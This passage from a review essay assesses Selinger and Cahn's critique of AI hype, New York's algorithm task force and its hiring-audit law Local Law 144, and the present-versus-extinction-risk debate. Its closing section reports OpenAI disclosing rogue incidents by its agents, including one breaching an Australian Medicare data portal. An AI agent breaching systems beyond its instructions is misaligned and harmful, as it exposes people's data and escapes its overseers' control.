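Selinger and Cahn don't reject every leap, and they call the rapid development of mRNA vaccines a remarkable breakthrough. But the vaccines show how hard it is to sort real technologies into the two kinds. In a March 2026 interview with Hendrix, Cahn stressed that scientists had tinkered with the vaccine platform for decades before governments funded a final push. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar history, and in 2020 Cahn called GPT-3 the product of decades of advances in machine learning. According to Cahn, the difference is that the vaccine researchers knew which problem they were trying to solve.

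### Pattern matching

The seventh chapter, "Upgrades in the Age of Generative AI", applies the idea to tools such as ChatGPT. Selinger and Cahn argue that these tools are sophisticated pattern-matching systems that simulate intelligence without truly understanding anything, and that they haven't come close to artificial general intelligence, the broad human-like ability that OpenAI and others are trying to build.

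They give political campaigns as an example of a bad use and doctors' messages to patients as a possible good one. The medical case fits their idea of an upgrade well. Doctors already write to patients through online portals, and a hurried doctor can easily sound cold. A chatbot could suggest kinder wording, and the doctor, who knows the medical facts, can correct the draft before sending it. Voters usually lack the knowledge to check a campaign's message, and the campaign may gain from a persuasive message whether or not it is true. Both judgements depend on whether somebody competent checks the text before it can do damage, not on whether the software understands what it writes.

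Selinger and Cahn were writing the introduction when Donald Trump was about to start his second term, so around the turn of 2025, and the book's assessment of the technology was more than a year old at publication. They were careful to say that the tools were "currently" pattern matchers. But by the end of 2026, "hasn't come close" is no longer a fair description of the best systems. The model behind the ten solutions in August was an early version of OpenAI's next main product, not a specialised theorem prover.

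The claim about understanding is harder to refute, because people who make it can count any performance as a better simulation. It has also become less informative. If pattern matching is enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, a buyer learns very little about a system's limits from hearing it called a pattern matcher. The buyer learns more from the failures. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten of the problems it received, so success on one hard question doesn't guarantee success on the next.

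### The bubble and the missing customers

Cahn was more dismissive in the March 2026 interview than in the book. He spoke of an AI bubble that "feels like it's constantly on the brink of bursting" and said that people's fear of missing out was starting to fade. He said senior product managers at the largest technology companies had told him that they pitched expensive new models to clients and then couldn't find a profitable use for them. Where a model could replace manual work, he said, running it cost more than paying people the minimum wage. He guaranteed that another buzzword would follow once AI lost its appeal, and urged governments to buy technology with that in mind.

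Cahn's evidence that AI lacked customers was thin even then, since it came second-hand from managers he didn't name. He also said in the same interview that companies were laying off whole teams of software developers, which is odd if they have no profitable use for AI. Selinger argued, however, that firms often blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Revenue figures since then are strong evidence against his view. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies were already at $100 billion a year in July. Revenue isn't profit, and some customers may be paying for experiments they will later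 drop, but companies don't usually spend that much on a product they can't find a use for.

Cahn's point about wages holds for some jobs but fails badly for others, because a model that is too expensive for sorting parcels can be cheap for expert work. At the prices OpenAI charged for another of its models, the computing needed to find the ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem, which is less than a full-time worker earns in a week on the federal minimum wage. Leech and colleagues put the October results at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost about ten times that, which is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

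His argument is stronger on the gap between activity and results. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). A company that counted lines of code would think it had nearly tripled its output. Selinger and Cahn make a similar complaint, that the industry sells faster content as if it were progress. But 30% more releases is a real gain that many firms would pay for.

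Falling share prices gave some support to the talk of a bubble that autumn. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about returns on AI spending, but also about financing and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Falling share prices mean that investors now expect smaller or later profits. They don't show that the products are useless, since people can go on using a technology for decades after the share prices of the companies behind it collapse.

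It is hard to say whether Cahn predicted any of this, because he gave neither a date nor a size for the crash. Mark Hurst, who praises the book in Creative Good's *In praise of moving slow*, argues that AI investment is already larger than anything in the dotcom bubble. The size of that investment indicates how much investors could lose if AI is a bubble, but it isn't enough to show that AI is one.

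### Starting from a problem

Selinger and Cahn's best argument would hold even if AI were capable and profitable. They write that the excitement over ChatGPT "gets problem-solving backward", since a few years earlier hardly anyone would have named the time it takes to write content as one of society's most pressing problems. Cahn told Hendrix that companies had spent billions on language models before asking what they were good for, and that nobody had set out to make the fake pornography that followed.

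Research often works backwards in this way, and sometimes it should. When OpenAI released its October results, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of strange new identities. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects some to come once people understand the ideas, as has happened with earlier mathematics. Requiring every project to begin with a known public need would have ruled out much useful science.

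The rule makes much more sense for buyers than for people exploring what a technology might one day do. A hospital or city agency has a limited budget, and people will suffer if the purchase goes wrong. It can ask the seller what problem the product solves, how anyone knows it works, and whether something duller would do the job. Those questions stay useful as models improve, because even a capable chatbot can be the wrong purchase for a clinic whose patients mainly need shorter waits for an appointment.

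## AI laws and the priority of present harms

A city can't check whether its software works unless somebody knows what software it uses. In 2018 New York launched a task force to examine the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions, including those about policing, school places and rubbish collection. Cahn attended the early meetings in place of his boss at the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and called himself "an appointee in all but title". In November 2019, a week after the task force published its report, he wrote a Fast Company article about what had gone wrong, *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*.

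### The automated decisions task force

The City Council had first considered requiring agencies to use only open-source decision software, whose code anyone can inspect. It settled for a task force to recommend ways to prevent bias and waste and to guarantee people a fair process. According to Cahn, the members couldn't agree on what an automated decision system was. City officials warned that a broad definition would cover every calculator and spreadsheet, and wanted to limit the work to algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn objected that some of the most powerful automation still runs on Excel or simple scripts.

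Cahn was right that a crude program can do as much damage as a sophisticated one if nobody checks its decisions. The officials' worry was also reasonable, but the task force could have addressed it by defining systems according to what they decide, such as who gets benefits, rather than how engineers build them.

Cahn also wrote that officials stalled and then refused to tell the task force's members which systems the city already used, although the city had "model cards" describing the purpose, training data and test results of dozens of them. The final report was 36 pages long, but only eight pages were recommendations. More than half of the report covered the task force's history, the members' CVs and thanks to witnesses.

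Some of this account is second-hand. Cahn stopped attending in January 2019, when he left his job to found S.T.O.P., before the outright refusals that spring. He doesn't say how he knows about the model cards. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) also reported that agencies wouldn't hand over even a basic list, but it quotes Cahn as a witness. The task force's slowness is easier to confirm. City & State (2025) reports that it took almost a year to hold its first public meeting. S.T.O.P.'s *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) describes a March 2019 letter in which advocates complained that the task force's only effort to involve the public was a website of a few pages.

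The city rejected the criticism. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a spokesperson said the review had included specific examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management. The three chairs of the ADS Task Force (2019), all city officials, wrote they were proud of its "consensus-based recommendations". The search for consensus may help explain why the recommendations were thin, because it gave officials a chance to block advice about their own agencies.

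The report did have some effect. Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post for an officer to oversee algorithms, though his successor, Eric Adams, cut it in 2022. The Council later required every agency to list its automated decision systems each year, roughly the information the task force had never managed to get. But each agency still compiles its own list. City & State (2023) reported that state auditors had found the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Three years later, another state audit raised the issue of the reliance on self-reporting, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson answered that the latest list contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies have become more open, or just that they have bought more software.

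### A pause on hiring software

The Council did propose binding rules on hiring, in a bill that would require bias audits of hiring software. Cahn and Justin Sherman, S.T.O.P.'s technology adviser, opposed it in an April 2021 Fast Company article, *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*. The full headline also calls for a ban, but in the article they propose a moratorium, during which employers would return to manual methods "until we have a framework that works".

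Cahn and Sherman argue that a weak law can be worse than none because it creates a false sense of security. Nobody had shown that the audits worked, and the bill let vendors decide much of what an audit would involve. An audit might also be too narrow. They write that approving a hiring system because its model seems fair is like calling a car safe because the engine runs well. An employer could use a carefully balanced scoring model but set a cut-off that excludes most of one group.

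Their moratorium would leave hiring to human managers, who also discriminate, and they barely discuss this drawback. In Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council* that November, Cahn and Evan Enzer, a law fellow at S.T.O.P., wrote that racism is rampant in human hiring, "but AI is even worse". Their main example is an Amazon tool that learned from the company's past hiring to mark down graduates of women's colleges. That shows software copying an employer's bias, not exceeding it. Scale would have been a stronger argument, since one vendor's product can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of companies.

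By then the Council had passed an amended bill by 38 votes to 4, and Cahn and Enzer were asking de Blasio to veto it. They complained that a company could fail its audit without consequences, that the public would see only a summary, and that the city didn't have the staff to enforce the rules. They wanted applicants to be able to sue. They also predicted that vendors would tell employers they could safely automate as long as they followed the rules, and that more companies would use biased AI as a result. S.T.O.P. (2021) had issued the same warning the day after the vote, when Cahn said the bill would protect civil rights "in name only".

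Other experts also found the bill weak. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2021) that it ignored age and disability bias and in effect asked employers only to obey existing civil rights law. Julia Stoyanovich, an NYU computer scientist who had sat on the task force, was more favourable. In NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools*, she said one of the bill's best parts was the requirement to tell people that software is evaluating them. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* notes that the bill became law after de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it.

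### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if it "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making". Since enforcement began in July 2023, employers in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the qualities it assesses. Violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each.

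The audit compares candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

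Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. Cahn and Enzer were therefore right about the lack of consequences, but applicants can still bring complaints under federal, state and city laws against discrimination. Cahn and Enzer were wrong to expect the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce the audit rules. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does that, and the Commission handles discrimination claims.

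### Whether the weak law did harm

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, each company decides for itself whether it meets that test. A company that says its managers merely consult the scores can conclude that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't check.

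The published audits are also hard to rely on. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*, and 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A single low ratio is not strong evidence of bias, because each audit contains many ratios and a few applicants can swing the ratio for a small group. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8.

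Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. They accept that this is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, at most 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Some audits tested the tool on scores from a random number generator instead of using real applicants.

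Enforcement was as poor as Cahn had feared. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 possible problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which the department had found only one.

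The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when the hotline loses most of them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint.

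All this shows that the law did little good. Cahn had predicted that it would do harm by spreading biased tools, and the evidence for that is thinner. Some vendors did treat an audit as a stamp of approval. Gerchick and colleagues quote one vendor as saying its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. But neither they nor the Comptroller measured whether the law led New York employers to buy more hiring software, which would require comparing them with similar employers elsewhere. A law that so few companies visibly follow also seems unlikely to have changed what many of them buy.

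Much of the critics' evidence against the law comes from disclosures the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and the missing data only because employers had to publish summaries. A veto would have prevented some false reassurance, but it wouldn't have imposed the moratorium Cahn wanted, and outsiders would now know even less about these tools. His proposed fixes have held up better than his call for a veto. For instance, a right to sue over a missing audit would help applicants whose complaints never reach the department.

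### Plans that leave out the police

In October 2021, a month before the hiring bill passed, New York City published a general AI strategy. S.T.O.P. (2021) accused the city of "whitewashing biased technology", saying the strategy completely omitted the NYPD's documented abuses of facial recognition and other AI. Cahn said that nobody could plan AI's future in the city "if we won't admit how it has been abused in the past". S.T.O.P. had already sued the NYPD that July for records on the accuracy and bias of its facial recognition, after the department rejected the group's entire request.

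He made a similar complaint in 2022 about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. In a letter to supporters titled *Biden's AI Surveillance Blueprint*, Cahn granted that the principles targeted some of the worst offenders in hiring, housing, education and finance. But he wrote that any plan that "ignores the threat of AI policing" was bound to fail. His colleague Patrick Lin addressed the same theme in a March 2024 *Tech Policy Press* article on gaps in New York's AI policy.

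Across two texts, Cahn argues that police AI already harms identifiable people, such as those whom officers arrest after a false match. He argues that governments' plans to protect the public from AI leave out the police and therefore fail where people need them most.

Cahn doesn't give enough support for the last step of his argument. Hiring software affects far more people than facial recognition searches do, though it doesn't put anyone in jail, and he never compares the two. A more modest conclusion wouldn't require ranking them. If a government thinks landlords and employers need rules for their AI, it has no obvious reason to exempt its own police, whose mistakes can do worse damage.

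A more complete plan probably would not have satisfied him either. In the letter he objects that the Blueprint ignores police AI, but also that it helps to normalise the technology. Adding safeguards for police use would answer the first objection but, for someone who wants a ban, strengthen the second. He also preferred no hiring law to a weak one. He has better grounds for this position in policing, because he fears that facial recognition will deter protest, which could happen even with accurate software and strict rules. Most of his objection to hiring tools would disappear if they treated everyone fairly.

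### Extinction and the distraction argument

Neither text mentions human extinction. Cahn compares some present harms with others, so a reader could agree with both texts and still want governments to prepare for much more dangerous AI.

Some critics claim that concern about extinction diverts attention from present harms. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that such talk distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". A web and news search found no text in which Cahn makes this claim, and no title on S.T.O.P.'s list of op-eds suggests it. He may still have made it, since a title doesn't show everything an op-ed argues, but his campaigning against the same harms is not enough reason to attribute it to him.

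The city strategy and the Blueprint both came out before May 2023, when more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a statement that made the risk of extinction front-page news. The debate that followed therefore can't explain why either plan left out the police.

One can put present harms first without believing that anyone has been distracted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues for doing so because researchers have limited resources and some problems are more urgent. That is a judgement about how to spend time and money, whereas the distraction argument is a causal claim, which evidence can count against.

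Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two steps. In the first, talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and turn companies' and politicians' attention to future systems. In the second, these effects are supposed to draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it held steady or grew.

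These figures don't settle the matter. Interest in almost every AI topic rose after ChatGPT, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. The search and funding data also come from a 2023 analysis, too early to capture slow changes in what foundations fund. Still, anyone who says that attention moved should be able to point to a decline somewhere, and these data don't show one. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control. One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, isn't a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

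Others argue for working on both. Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a rights group focused on current problems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention. Laws addressing the two kinds of risk often need the same legal mechanisms. Local Law 144 let companies decide whether it applied to them and left enforcement to a department that waited for complaints. A law on catastrophic risks with those faults would probably fail in the same way.

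Present and future harms had also become harder to tell apart by 2026. An AI system acting against its instructions had long been a standard example of a future danger. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June, one of these agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, reported that an OpenAI safety researcher saw a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers and thought the two fields needed to close it.

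Because the breach has already happened, a policy that puts existing harms first now has to cover runaway agents as well as false matches and biased hiring tools. Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, and it doesn't show that AI will wipe people out. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Cahn had complained of a similar problem in New York in 2019, when the people responsible for oversight couldn't find out what the software was doing.
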